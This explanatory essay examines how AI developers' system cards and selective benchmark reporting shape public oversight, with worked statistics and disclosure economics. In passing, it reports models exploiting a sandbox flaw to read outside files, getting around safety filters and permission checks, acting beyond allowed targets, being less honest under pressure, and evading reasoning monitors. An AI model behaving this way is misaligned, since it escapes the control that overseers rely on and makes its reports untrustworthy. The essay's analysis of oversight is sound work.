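# How curated disclosure by AI developers shapes public oversight of deployed systems

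## What AI developers publish and what public oversight requires

Most of what the public knows about an AI system comes from its developer or deployer. The developer trains the model, and the deployer puts a system based on that model into use, as a bank does when it adds a chatbot to its website. One company may be both. These organisations decide which test results to publish, which accidents to announce and which outsiders may look at their records. Disclosure is any release of information about an AI system by its developer or deployer. It is curated when the organisation also chooses the content, wording, timing and audience. Curated disclosure may still be entirely true, and much of it is careful and unflattering.

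Public oversight is the ability of people outside an AI company to learn what a system does, check it, and get something changed. How much oversight curated disclosure allows is an open question, and it matters because the public has little other information about many systems.

### One system card

Developers publish a system card with a model release to report their tests, the risks they see and their safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is a recent and fairly full example. It is more than 200 pages long, and Anthropic has since replaced both models with version 5.2.

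Anthropic discloses a lot about Fable and Mythos, most of which a company seeking only to promote itself would have left out. The two are the same model with different safeguards, and the looser set is for vetted customers. Anthropic judges that the model could give someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new kind. The company raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) from "very low" to "low". It acknowledges that the model is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It also reports that an outside testing partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed-off computing environment for the test, and read files outside it.

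Readers have to take some published claims on trust. Anthropic monitored the model during use inside the company and found it getting around safety filters or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (individual outputs from the model). That rate allows for almost 1,000 cases in every ten million completions. Outsiders cannot read those completions, measure how many cases the monitoring missed, or judge Anthropic's view that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no goal of its own. Anthropic also reports that its monitoring found no long-running strategic deception, but this directly shows only what the monitoring detected and is therefore indirect evidence about the model.

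Anthropic also states that it ran most of the evaluations itself. This matters when outside evaluators get different results, as they sometimes do. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) includes both in-house and outside results. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, OpenAI's own tests on biological threats showed very little change since the previous model, while the outside firm Sequitur Research found large improvements. It is unclear which result is more accurate, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing both. But someone who saw only the in-house results would have concluded that the capability had barely changed.

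Developers also leave some information out altogether. *Behold Mythos!*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists size, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed for the June 2026 predecessors of Fable and Mythos 5.1. In the September card, Anthropic describes the training data briefly and in general terms, as a proprietary mix of public web material, other datasets and text generated by other models.

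### The kinds of document

The system card grew out of the model card, a much shorter document that Margaret Mitchell, Simone Wu, Andrew Zaldivar and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). They wanted every trained model to come with a brief statement of its intended uses and of how well it performs under different conditions, including for different groups of people. *The Claude 4 System Card is a Wild Read*, an essay from the week after that model's launch, compares the original idea to a nutrition label. It blames competition for the later shift, in which the leading developers stopped publishing architecture details and safety testing took their place.

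Several other documents have grown up alongside the cards.

| Document | Who writes it, and what it holds | Main readers | Outside approval before publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Developer: intended uses and test results for one model | Engineers choosing a model | None |
| System card | Developer: tests, risks and safeguards at a release | Researchers, journalists, business customers, regulators | None, though outside testers may supply results |
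| Safety framework | Developer: which capabilities it will test for, and what it will do when they appear | The same, and the developer's own staff | None |
| Risk report | Developer: its assessment of the dangers from its models, updated between releases | Researchers and policymakers | None as a rule |
| Incident report | Usually the developer or deployer: what went wrong, and the response | Affected parties, press, regulators | None as a rule |
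| Misuse report | Developer: how people abused its models, and what it did about them | Security teams, police, press | None |
| Fact sheet for public buyers | Vendor: answers to an agency's questions about a product | Procurement officers | The agency can decline to buy, which is not the same as verifying the answers |

Anthropic's safety framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic also keeps a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to show how it meets legal duties in California and the European Union.

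The approvals that do exist are mostly internal. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company's risk determinations may go to its Safety Advisory Group, with a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board overseeing them. Outside bodies take part as testers. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), the research organisation METR, and Frontier Design examined the model underlying Fable 5.2 before its release. The September card describes such input as contributing to Anthropic's launch decisions, but Anthropic makes those decisions and writes the card.

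Some projects compare developers' disclosures. Free Systems' *Model Cards* turns the documents into trading cards so that people can spot gaps in the reporting, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on how much they publish.

### Disclosure, transparency, scrutiny, oversight, accountability

People use these words almost interchangeably, and a company can supply one of them without the others.

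Anthropic's disclosure of the sandbox episode was curated because Anthropic also chose to rate the episode "low severity" and to publish it on the day of the launch. By contrast, when a court orders a company to hand over its internal emails unedited, the company still releases the information but no longer chooses what to include or how to present it.

Transparency, unlike the act of disclosure, is the extent to which outsiders can find out what they want to know, including things the developer never thought to mention. A developer who lets anyone download a model's weights (the numbers the model learned in training) creates some transparency, because outsiders can then run tests the developer never considered. The same developer may still be quite opaque about where the training data came from.

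Scrutinizing a developer's system card can require information that the card does not contain. Anthropic's cards assess how much its models speed up the company's own AI research. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported no sign of a sustained doubling in pace due to AI. A few days before the Fable 5.2 card appeared, METR estimated the speed-up inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi compared that estimate with the new card and objected that Anthropic could not be confident that the model fell short of its threshold for automated research. thezvi acknowledged that the objection is weaker because METR's figure concerned a newer internal model, though one of similar ability.

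However, neither METR nor a blogger can make Anthropic change anything. Oversight requires the power to force changes as well as the knowledge. A regulator has both if it can demand the records, rerun the tests and order a fix.

A company is accountable when it has to answer for what it has already done and faces consequences if the answer is bad. Linford (2026), in *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court*, reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November over 80 incidents in which the company lost control of its systems, including a July breach of the AI platform Hugging Face. The suit obliges OpenAI to respond to an audience it did not choose, though filing it does not prove the claims.

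### Four steps, any of which can fail

Public oversight of a fact about a system is possible only if someone inside the company records the fact, the company releases it, an outsider checks it, and someone with the power to act on it does so.

Suppose a city housing office buys a chatbot to answer tenants' questions. Tenants have 30 days to appeal an eviction notice, but the chatbot tells some of them they have 60.

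- *Nobody records it.* The vendor deletes every conversation when the tenant closes the window. If a journalist asks, the vendor can reply in good faith that it knows of no errors.
- *Nobody releases it.* The vendor keeps the conversations, and one of its engineers finds 400 wrong deadlines in 20,000 of them. The vendor tells neither the city nor the tenants.
- *Nobody checks it.* The vendor announces 400 errors, calls them minor and keeps the transcripts private. A tenants' union cannot tell whether 400 is the right count, or whether "minor" includes a family that lost its home.
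- *Nobody acts on it.* The union gets the transcripts and proves the mistake. But the city's contract has no clause that compels a correction, and no regulator has authority over the chatbot.

In all four versions, the next tenant is still told 60 days. Oversight fails if any one of the four steps fails, so a company can publish a great deal in good faith and still leave the public with no oversight.

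People can gather some facts without the company. A tenant who took a screenshot of a wrong answer from the chatbot has a record that the vendor didn't make, and the union could start from there. But one screenshot proves only one error. A city would usually need to know the error rate before deciding whether to switch the chatbot off, and somebody has to see the vendor's records to work that out.

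### A deployed system is more than a model

A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text. The system the tenant uses also includes standing instructions that the model receives before the tenant's question (the system prompt), filters that block certain requests or answers, and perhaps tools for searching the city's records. Changing any of these can change what the system does, even if the model's weights stay the same.

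Fable and Mythos are sold as two products but share one set of weights. A deployed model's behavior also depends on its system prompt. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on its own chat site, the safety instructions there improved the model's handling of harmful requests. Filters can even change which model answers. Help Net Security reports that when Fable 5.2 blocks a cybersecurity request, Anthropic serves an answer from an older model, Opus 4.8, and that for biology it uses Opus 5. A customer who chose Fable may therefore be reading the output of a model with a different system card.

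A test score applies to the configuration tested, which may not be the one on sale. For the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic tested the model as an agent (carrying out tasks on a computer) without the extra safeguards that customers get. It refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. The product presumably does better, but readers can't tell from this result by how much. For an update to an earlier model, described in *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, OpenAI measured safety at the lowest reasoning setting, because most people use the model that way, and capability at the highest, to find the upper limit. Both choices are sensible, but they mean that OpenAI hasn't measured safety at the highest setting, which users can select.

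The other difficulty is that a system may change soon after launch. When OpenAI opened a web page for ongoing safety results, it explained that "system cards describe safety metrics at launch" (quoted in Tom's Guide, *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*). Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. By 11 June, according to the card's changelog, Anthropic had changed the behaviour of one group of safeguards and rewritten the passages about them.

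OpenAI made a larger change on 3 October 2025, when it updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. By its own account, the update cut the responses that fell short of its standards by 65–80%. It also left the August launch card out of date on that subject. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which compares the old and new versions, came out on 27 October, 24 days after the update.

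Even the model name shown to users does not reliably identify the model they are using. The GPT-6.2 card of 17 November covers two models, Astra and Sol. Six days later, OpenAI began offering "GPT-6.2" in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, but this was a version of Sol tuned for everyday chat, according to the Japanese outlet Mynavi News' *ChatGPTに「GPT-6.2」が登場* (2026). OpenAI did not change the models in its products for office work and programming.

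Developers do document many of these changes. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* index page lists addenda and update cards next to the main cards, including *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) of 7 October and a further addendum for Luna of 29 October. To find out how Luna currently behaves, a reader has to read the launch card and then the amendments in order. These documents cover only the changes that OpenAI makes. If the housing office rewrites its chatbot's instructions, the developer may never hear of it, and no system card will change.

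## How true statements can be selected to mislead

Suppose a vendor tests its housing chatbot on ten kinds of tenant question. The chatbot handles nine kinds well and usually gets eviction deadlines wrong. The vendor publishes only the nine good results, with the correct scores. Every sentence in the announcement is true, but a city official who believes it will wrongly conclude that the chatbot is ready for tenants.

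Selection means releasing some true findings and holding back others. It misleads when a reader who believes everything published reaches a conclusion that the complete findings would not support. This definition does not depend on motive, because the official is misinformed whether the vendor dropped the tenth test to hide the problem or because an engineer thought the questions were badly written.

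Selecting true statements to mislead differs from lying, which requires a statement that the vendor knows to be false. An error is a false statement made in good faith. For example, the change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) records that the company corrected its scores on HealthBench, a health test, after finding that it had set up the test incorrectly. Plain secrecy means releasing nothing. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* describes one such case, in which OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 without a system card. Readers at least knew that OpenAI had told them nothing about that model's safety tests.

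Disclosure distorts the picture when a vendor chooses what to publish after seeing the results, or chooses a test because of the result it is likely to give. Leaving results out does not always have this effect. A vendor that published the first five of the ten tests it ran, whatever the scores, would omit half its results without favouring the good ones.

### Missing tests and favourable conditions

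A developer can leave a whole subject out of its disclosures. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares seven developers and lists more than ten reported tests of biological and chemical risk for Claude Opus 4 and none for DeepSeek R1.

A developer can also publish a score without the comparison readers need to interpret it. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models on six biological and chemical tests and showed that it was somewhat better. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, added human experts' scores from other publications. Gemini beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. This comparison is rough, because the experts took a harder version of the virology test, but it is much more informative about the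 danger than a comparison with earlier Gemini models.

A developer can have good reason to drop a test once every new model scores close to the maximum, because the test no longer helps distinguish between them. OpenAI dropped two tests from the Astra card for this reason and named both. It also replaced two of the three tests it had used for its highest level of biological risk, but printed Astra's scores on the old ones a final time, so readers can check whether the old tests would have pointed to a different conclusion.

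The conditions of a test can matter as much as the choice of test. OpenAI gave its o3 model a virology test from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, in a format where the model picks one correct answer. o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59%, which looked like no progress. SecureBio later gave both models a harder format that required finding every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. OpenAI had stated which format it used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation for the harder one, so this is poor evidence of intent to mislead. But readers of the o3 report could not have known that the easier format might have hidden an improvement.

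### The best of ten identical models

Repeating a test and publishing only the best result can create an improvement out of nothing.

Suppose a developer has ten equally good variants of a chatbot, each with a true rating of 1,200. The measured ratings come from a limited number of people's votes, so each differs from the true rating by a random amount. Suppose these errors have a standard deviation of 15 points, so that about two thirds of the measurements fall between 1,185 and 1,215. The developer measures all ten variants and publishes the highest rating.

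If the errors follow the usual bell curve (a normal distribution), the highest of ten measurements lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the true value:

1,200 + 1.54 × 15 ≈ 1,223

The developer has gained 23 points without improving anything. A single variant has a 16% chance of scoring above 1,215, but there is about an 82% chance that at least one of the ten will. Testing more variants raises the figure further, but each one adds less than the one before.

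| Identical variants measured | Average of the highest rating |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 1,208 |
| 10 | 1,223 |
| 27 | 1,230 |
| 50 | 1,234 |

If the winner were measured again using only fresh votes, its score would return to 1,200 on average. Combining the old votes with an equal number of fresh ones would roughly halve the false gain. In practice, variants also differ in quality, so the winner is probably somewhat better than the rest. A reader who doesn't know how many variants the developer tried can't tell how much of the lead is real.

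### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Chatbot Arena, also called LMArena and now Arena, is a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that gives more credit for beating strong opponents. The method assumes that nobody has selected the favourable results beforehand.

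Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies were testing many model variants privately and releasing the one they preferred, without the public seeing the other scores. They combined records of about two million head-to-head battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find unreleased models, they also collected about 5,800 battles from the leaderboard's live site in early 2025, including the models' answers about their own identity. They counted 27 private variants from Meta before its Llama 4 release and 10 from Google, but none from academic labs.

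The researchers then tested this themselves by submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger Aya model received 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Eight of the thirteen authors worked at Cohere, which makes Aya and competes on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say they began the study after noticing that the site showed one of their models less often than its rivals. They also complain about who receives the site's data and how the site retires models.

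Arena disputed much of the paper. Its operators replied that their policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any provider could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that they had helped Cohere itself test nine models in 2025. They pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped. By their analysis, testing 50 variants adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the gain shrinks to zero with new votes. They also said, in a statement quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, that they publish a score only for the model the provider releases.

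That last point doesn't answer the objection, because the provider decides which model to release after seeing the scores. The overlapping margins don't answer it either. Both sides agree that the 17-point gap between identical copies was chance, and Singh and colleagues object that a company can benefit from chance if it gets several tries.

Arena has a stronger case on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. By the arithmetic above, those gains would require standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points. The margins on the Aya-Vision-8B ratings were roughly ±21 points, which suggests a standard deviation near 11 if they are the usual 95% margins. Chance alone would then raise the top score among 27 variants by about 20 points. A gain of 100 points would require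 real differences in quality between variants, and finding the best of those is a legitimate use of testing.

Singh and colleagues proposed that the site permanently publish every variant's score and limit each provider to, for example, three private variants at a time. If a provider had tested more than ten variants in parallel, Arena planned instead to label its rating "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. The developer in the worked example tested exactly ten, so it would have got its 23 points without the label.

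### Llama 4 Maverick: testing one version and releasing another

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025 as a model anyone could download. The announcement, which Willison (2025) reproduced, advertised "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena" (Elo is a rating scale borrowed from chess). The downloadable model was a different version.

LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. According to The Decoder (2025), that version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena said in a statement, also posted by Willison, that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters. The downloadable version ranked below several older rivals, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A user quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind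 in benchmark rankings* found it in 32nd place.

In Meta's partial defence, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledges that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled the model "experimental". But Meta did not say that the score did not apply to the free model. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page ranks the free model 15th of the 101 models it tracked at the time, so it was fairly capable by other measures. The score was misleading about how much people would like the free model's answers. By September 2025, LMArena had a written policy of listing only generally available models.

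Developers have sound reasons to test a version that nobody can buy. Anthropic ran the dangerous-capability tests for Claude Opus 4.6 on two partly trained versions, the final version, and a "helpful-only" version, according to the company's system card, which thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. A helpful-only version is trained to go along with harmful requests. Anthropic uses this version to find out what the model could do if its refusals failed.

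### Results before and after safeguards

A test of the model without safeguards estimates what someone could do with it after stealing the weights or finding a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the model's refusals). A test with safeguards on estimates what an ordinary customer can get from the product. A good result on one test is weak evidence of a good result on the other. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, warns that a developer who reports only results with safeguards on can make a model look less dangerous than it would be after a jailbreak.

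One of OpenAI's tests for Astra has 60 multiple-choice questions on the practical know-how involved in making a biological weapon. OpenAI compares the score with an expert benchmark of 80%. Astra answered 38 questions correctly, for a score of 63%, well below the benchmark. But it refused to answer 16 of the others and got 6 wrong. If each refusal counts as a correct answer, its score rises to 90%.

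The lower score, 63%, measures how much help Astra gave, and the higher score is a deliberately cautious estimate of what it knows. If OpenAI had published only the 63%, the figure would have been accurate, but readers would have wrongly concluded that Astra had not passed the benchmark. OpenAI published both scores and treated Astra as having passed.

Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign by itself. The helpful-only version was far from capable of doing so, and the finished model refused to take part. The first result is more reassuring because it doesn't depend on the model continuing to refuse.

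### Percentages without counts

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it described a new test inspired by the Hugging Face breach. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and measures whether the model goes beyond the target it is allowed to attack. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, and Astra in "0% of cases".

The announcement gives these percentages but not the number of test runs. If Astra stayed within bounds in all of 20 runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence, compared with 0.3% if it did so in all of 1,000 runs. OpenAI specifies that Sol ran without its production safeguards, but the sentence doesn't make clear whether Astra did too. Six days after launch, OpenAI updated the alignment section of the system card to caution that seeing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

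A large number of tests can also be uninformative when the number of failures is missing. OpenAI writes in the summary at the front of the Astra card that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. That would be true whether the counts were 2 and 4 or 2,000 and 4,000, and anyone deciding whether to let the model work unsupervised would want to know the actual counts.

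### Reports that arrive after the launch

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, claiming that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that the company had still not published a safety report, so for weeks the public had only the favourable part of the information. The report that Reed and colleagues later studied is dated 27 June.

Google had promised the White House that it would publish reports for significant new models. Transformer notes the counterargument that Google did not promise to publish them on launch day. But the safety information appeared after customers had begun using Gemini, too late for any outside objection to delay the release. It could still help someone decide whether to keep using the model.

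xAI's card for Grok 4.20, dated 7 April 2026, also describes a model that was already available to the public at the time of writing.

### One risk in three system cards

Biological risk is a useful comparison because developers often use the same tests. Two of these tests appear in both xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) and OpenAI's Astra card.

| | Grok 4.20 (xAI, April 2026) | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, September 2026) |
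|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 54%; human baseline 22% | 56%, or 63% with refusals counted as correct; expert average 22% |
| Number of virology questions | Not given | 322 |
| ProtocolQA (fixing failed lab procedures) | 79%, multiple choice; human baseline 79% | 41%, or 45% with refusals counted as correct; open-ended answers |
| Score that OpenAI or xAI treats as a warning sign | None given | 31% for virology, 54% for ProtocolQA |
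| Overall judgement | Not "significantly more risk" than earlier models | "High" but not "Critical" |

On ProtocolQA, xAI let Grok choose from a list of answers, while OpenAI had rewritten 108 questions so that Astra had to produce its own. A reader who saw only the scores might think Grok was nearly twice as good as Astra.

xAI describes its scores as "pre-mitigation", or before safeguards. But it also writes that it tested the final released model unless it states otherwise, and it had trained that model to refuse harmful requests. The card doesn't explain how xAI dealt with refusals, so the 54% might understate what Grok knows. xAI also doesn't say which format of the virology test it used, which, as the o3 case showed, can change the score considerably.

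Publishing the numbers lets readers catch mistakes. xAI writes that Grok does worse than humans on CloningScenarios, a test about genetic cloning, but its table gives Grok 67% and humans 60%. The company also calls the results "broadly similar" to those of Grok 4, although the score on this test rose from 45% to 67% and the score on reading scientific figures rose from 29% to 66%.

Readers of the Astra card can see that Astra exceeded three of OpenAI's four warning levels for "High" risk and fell short on ProtocolQA, and they can judge whether OpenAI set those levels sensibly. They can't repeat all the tests, because OpenAI keeps some questions private.

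In its June card for Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of its threshold for helping to create new kinds of weapon, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". The admission is useful, but when a conclusion rests on weighing many pieces of evidence, outsiders can only dispute it effectively if the developer says which results would have changed its mind. The same problem arises with the June card for Claude Sonnet 5, where Anthropic describes the help the model could give to weapon makers as "limited".

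### Turning a vague claim into a checkable one

A checkable claim is precise enough, and comes with enough evidence, that an outsider could find it false. STREAM is an attempt to get developers to make more of these. McCaslin and colleagues drew it up with advice from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. It has 28 criteria, which ask:

- what danger the test concerns, and what score would indicate it;
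- how many questions there were, and who or what graded the answers;
- which version of the model the developer tested, with which safeguards, and how hard the testers tried to draw out its abilities;
- how much the results varied between runs;
- how people or other models did on the same test;
- what the developer concluded, and what would have proved it wrong.

Graders give each criterion full, half or no credit. The paper includes sample wording for each. In one sample, an imaginary developer registers in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence against expert-level laboratory skill, and that a score of 60% or more would call for further testing. The developer can't change the threshold after seeing the result.

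Reed and colleagues, all three of whom helped write the STREAM standard, applied it to the reports for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which all predated it. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met in part or in full by at least one report, and seven were met by none. No report included a sample question, a full account of how the testers had prompted the model, or a specific result that would have overturned the conclusion. The researchers sent their gradings to the companies for comment before publishing.

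xAI's statement that Grok 4.20 does not pose "significantly more risk than prior generations of models" shows what difference the standard could make. An outsider can't test it, because xAI doesn't define "significantly" or say how it measures risk. A checkable version for virology might read:

> Before testing, we decided that a gain of more than 5 percentage points over Grok 4 on the Virology Capabilities Test would count as a significant increase in risk. We tested Grok 4 and Grok 4.20 with refusal training removed, on all 322 questions, five times each. An answer counted only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones. Grok 4.20 averaged 54%, Grok 4 averaged 55%, and human experts averaged 22%.

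xAI published the three scores, but the other details are invented for the example. A researcher with access to the models could repeat this test, get 62% for Grok 4.20 and show that the claim was wrong. The new version also shows more clearly than the original that matching Grok 4 is not very reassuring, because Grok 4 already scored more than twice as high as the experts.

STREAM acknowledges most of its limits. It covers only chemical and biological question-and-answer tests. It grades the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for describing a poor test thoroughly. Because some details would help people build weapons, STREAM suggests that the developer show those to an independent body, which then vouches for them in the report. STREAM also assesses only the tests that appear in a report, so it would not reveal that a developer had run another test and left it out. Catching such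 omissions would require developers to publish a list of planned tests beforehand, as medical researchers do when they register trials.

### Long reports can hide things too

Developers can fairly reply that every report has to leave some results out. They test many versions of a model during training, and few readers would benefit from seeing all the results. McCaslin and colleagues accept that companies write these reports on tight commercial schedules, and they tried to write criteria that companies could mostly answer in a few sentences each.

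Asking developers for longer reports can also make the problem worse. In *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card*, dave.engineer (2025) went through the 150-page card on launch day because the marketing material was superficial. Most customers won't do that, so a developer can disclose an awkward result on page 140 and expect few people to see it.

Inconsistent layouts also make disclosures harder to review. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 model cards from Hugging Face and the documentation of five leading models, and found 947 different section names, including 97 for information about use alone. The paper also presents an automated system that scores how completely developers cover a list of topics. xAI and Anthropic both scored about 80%, but the system gives credit for detail without checking whether it is accurate. xAI's Grok 4.20 card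 is eight pages long and Anthropic's cards run to hundreds, so developers with similar scores can provide very different amounts of evidence.

A good summary at the front helps readers of a long document, provided that the developer includes bad news as well as good. OpenAI opens the Astra card with seven points about safety. Most describe improvements, but in the fifth OpenAI discloses that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that the model can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers instruct it to. The supporting experiments come much later in the card, where specialists can look for them.

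## What readers can infer from what is left out

The housing vendor that published nine good results and held back the tenth was relying on readers not to notice the gap. An official who knew that the vendor had run ten tests would probably have guessed that the tenth went badly. Economists argue more generally that if readers assume the worst about whatever a company leaves out, the company gains nothing by leaving it out. A law against lying would then be enough to make companies disclose everything, without a law requiring them to publish.

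### The unravelling argument

Suppose many developers have each tested a chatbot for safety and received a score from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. Each developer can publish its true score or stay silent, but it can't lie. Buyers pay more for a chatbot they think is safer. When a developer stays silent, buyers assume its score is the average for all the silent developers.

If nobody publishes, buyers assume every developer has the average score of 50. A developer that scored 80 is underrated by 30 points, so it publishes, and so does everyone else above 50. The developers that are still silent have an average score of 25, which gives those between 25 and 50 a reason to publish too. The average among silent developers falls to 12.5, then to 6.25, and after seven rounds only developers with scores below 1 are still silent.

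Developers keep publishing their scores until only those with a score of zero are silent, a process economists call unravelling. If everyone below some score T is silent, buyers assume that a silent developer scores T/2. A developer just below T could show that its score is almost twice that, so it publishes. Describing this in rounds is only a way to explain it, since buyers and developers who could think it all through would reach the end at once.

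*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) showed that the argument works even for a seller with no competitors. Grossman's example is a box that holds up to 100 apples. If the seller doesn't label the box, buyers should conclude that it is empty, because a seller with three apples would have written "at least three". Buyers should read "at least six" as exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". Grossman was interested in single sellers because consumers tend to know least about new products, which often come from only one firm.

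Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can hide any of his data but can't falsify it. The buyer suspects that anything missing is unfavourable, so the salesman does best by revealing everything that matters to the buyer's decision.

The argument depends on these premises:

- Readers know that the company has the information.
- The company can publish it for free, and readers can verify it.
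- Readers are sceptical enough to assume the worst about anything missing.

Milgrom acknowledged that the premise about readers' knowledge is strong. In his model, the buyer can verify both the salesman's data and the statement "I have reported everything I know." Hardly any reader of a system card can verify such a statement from a developer.

### If readers don't know whether the company ran the test

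A developer that publishes no score may not have one. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) tries to explain why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would change their company's share price but not its future earnings. In the paper's model, a manager may have no such information, and one who has none can't prove it.

Suppose that 1,000 developers have chatbots and only half of them have tested theirs. The 500 untested chatbots would have scored 50 on average. If the tested developers stay silent whenever they score below 41.4, there will be about 207 of them, with an average of 20.7. The average of all 707 silent developers is then

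(500 × 50 + 207 × 20.7) / 707 ≈ 41.4

Buyers therefore treat a silent developer as if it had scored 41.4. Developers that scored lower prefer to stay silent and those that scored higher prefer to publish, so none has a reason to change.

For other cases, let *p* be the chance that a developer has not run the test. The threshold T is the score at which publishing and silence are equally good, so it must equal the average of the silent:

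T = [50*p* + (1 − *p*) × (T/100) × (T/2)] / [*p* + (1 − *p*) × (T/100)]

The top line adds up the untested developers, who average 50, and the tested ones below T, who average T/2. The bottom line is the share of all developers who are silent. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, gives a version of this equation that works for any distribution of scores. When all scores from 0 to 100 are equally likely, the solution is

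T = 100√*p* / (1 + √*p*)

| Chance that a developer has tested | Tested developers stay silent below | Share of silent developers that are hiding a score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 | 29% |
| 90% | 24 | 68% |
| 99% | 9 | 90% |

A small doubt about whether a developer ran the test is enough to stop the unravelling. Even when 99% of developers have tested, those in the bottom 9% of scores can stay silent and get more credit than they deserve. Buyers are right on average, but they can't tell which silent developers are hiding a bad score. This hurts the developers that never tested, because buyers suspect them too and value their chatbots below 50.

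Outsiders may also be unable to tell a withheld bad result from an inconclusive test. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives an example in which a seller's test occasionally fails to produce a clear result. A seller who learns that the product is bad says nothing. Buyers can't tell whether the result was bad or inconclusive, so they think slightly better of the product than they should. AI tests do go wrong for innocent reasons, as OpenAI's mistake in setting up HealthBench showed, so outsiders can't rule that out when a developer reports no result.

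### If readers don't know how many tests there were

Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time for only a few results. The salesman then reports the best ones, and the buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst one reported. This works well if the buyer knows how many results there are.

Suppose a developer runs ten tests, each equally likely to give any score from 0 to 100, and puts the best three in its summary. Those scores might be 91, 82 and 73, which average 82. A reader who knows that these are the best three of ten can work out that the other seven scored at most 73, so their expected average is between 36 and 37. The expected average for all ten is then about 50. A reader who thinks there were only three tests will take the average to be 82.

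Readers could use the same knowledge to correct the rating of the developer that measured ten identical chatbots and published the highest result. If they knew there were ten, they could subtract the 23 points. A developer can therefore tell readers a lot by disclosing how many tests it ran, even if it publishes few of the scores.

### If publishing is costly or readers can't verify the result

Suppose that publishing costs a developer the equivalent of 10 points, perhaps because it has to pay for an audit or because rivals will learn something useful. A developer that scored 15 would end up with only 5 after publishing. In general, if the cost is *c*, the developer at the threshold is indifferent when

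T − *c* = T/2, so T = 2*c*

If publishing costs 10, developers who score below 20 stay silent, and buyers credit them with a score of 10. If it costs 50, even a developer with a perfect score gains nothing from publishing. Smith attributes this idea to Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983). A silent developer may therefore have a fairly decent product and a good reason for keeping quiet.

Verification is a separate problem. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which anyone can check on a scale, with a promise that the product will make the buyer happy. Similarly, people can check which medical school a doctor attended, but his claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world" is too vague to check. If developers with scores of 30 and 90 can both claim 90 without being caught, buyers will learn to ignore the claim, and the better developer will have no way to stand out.

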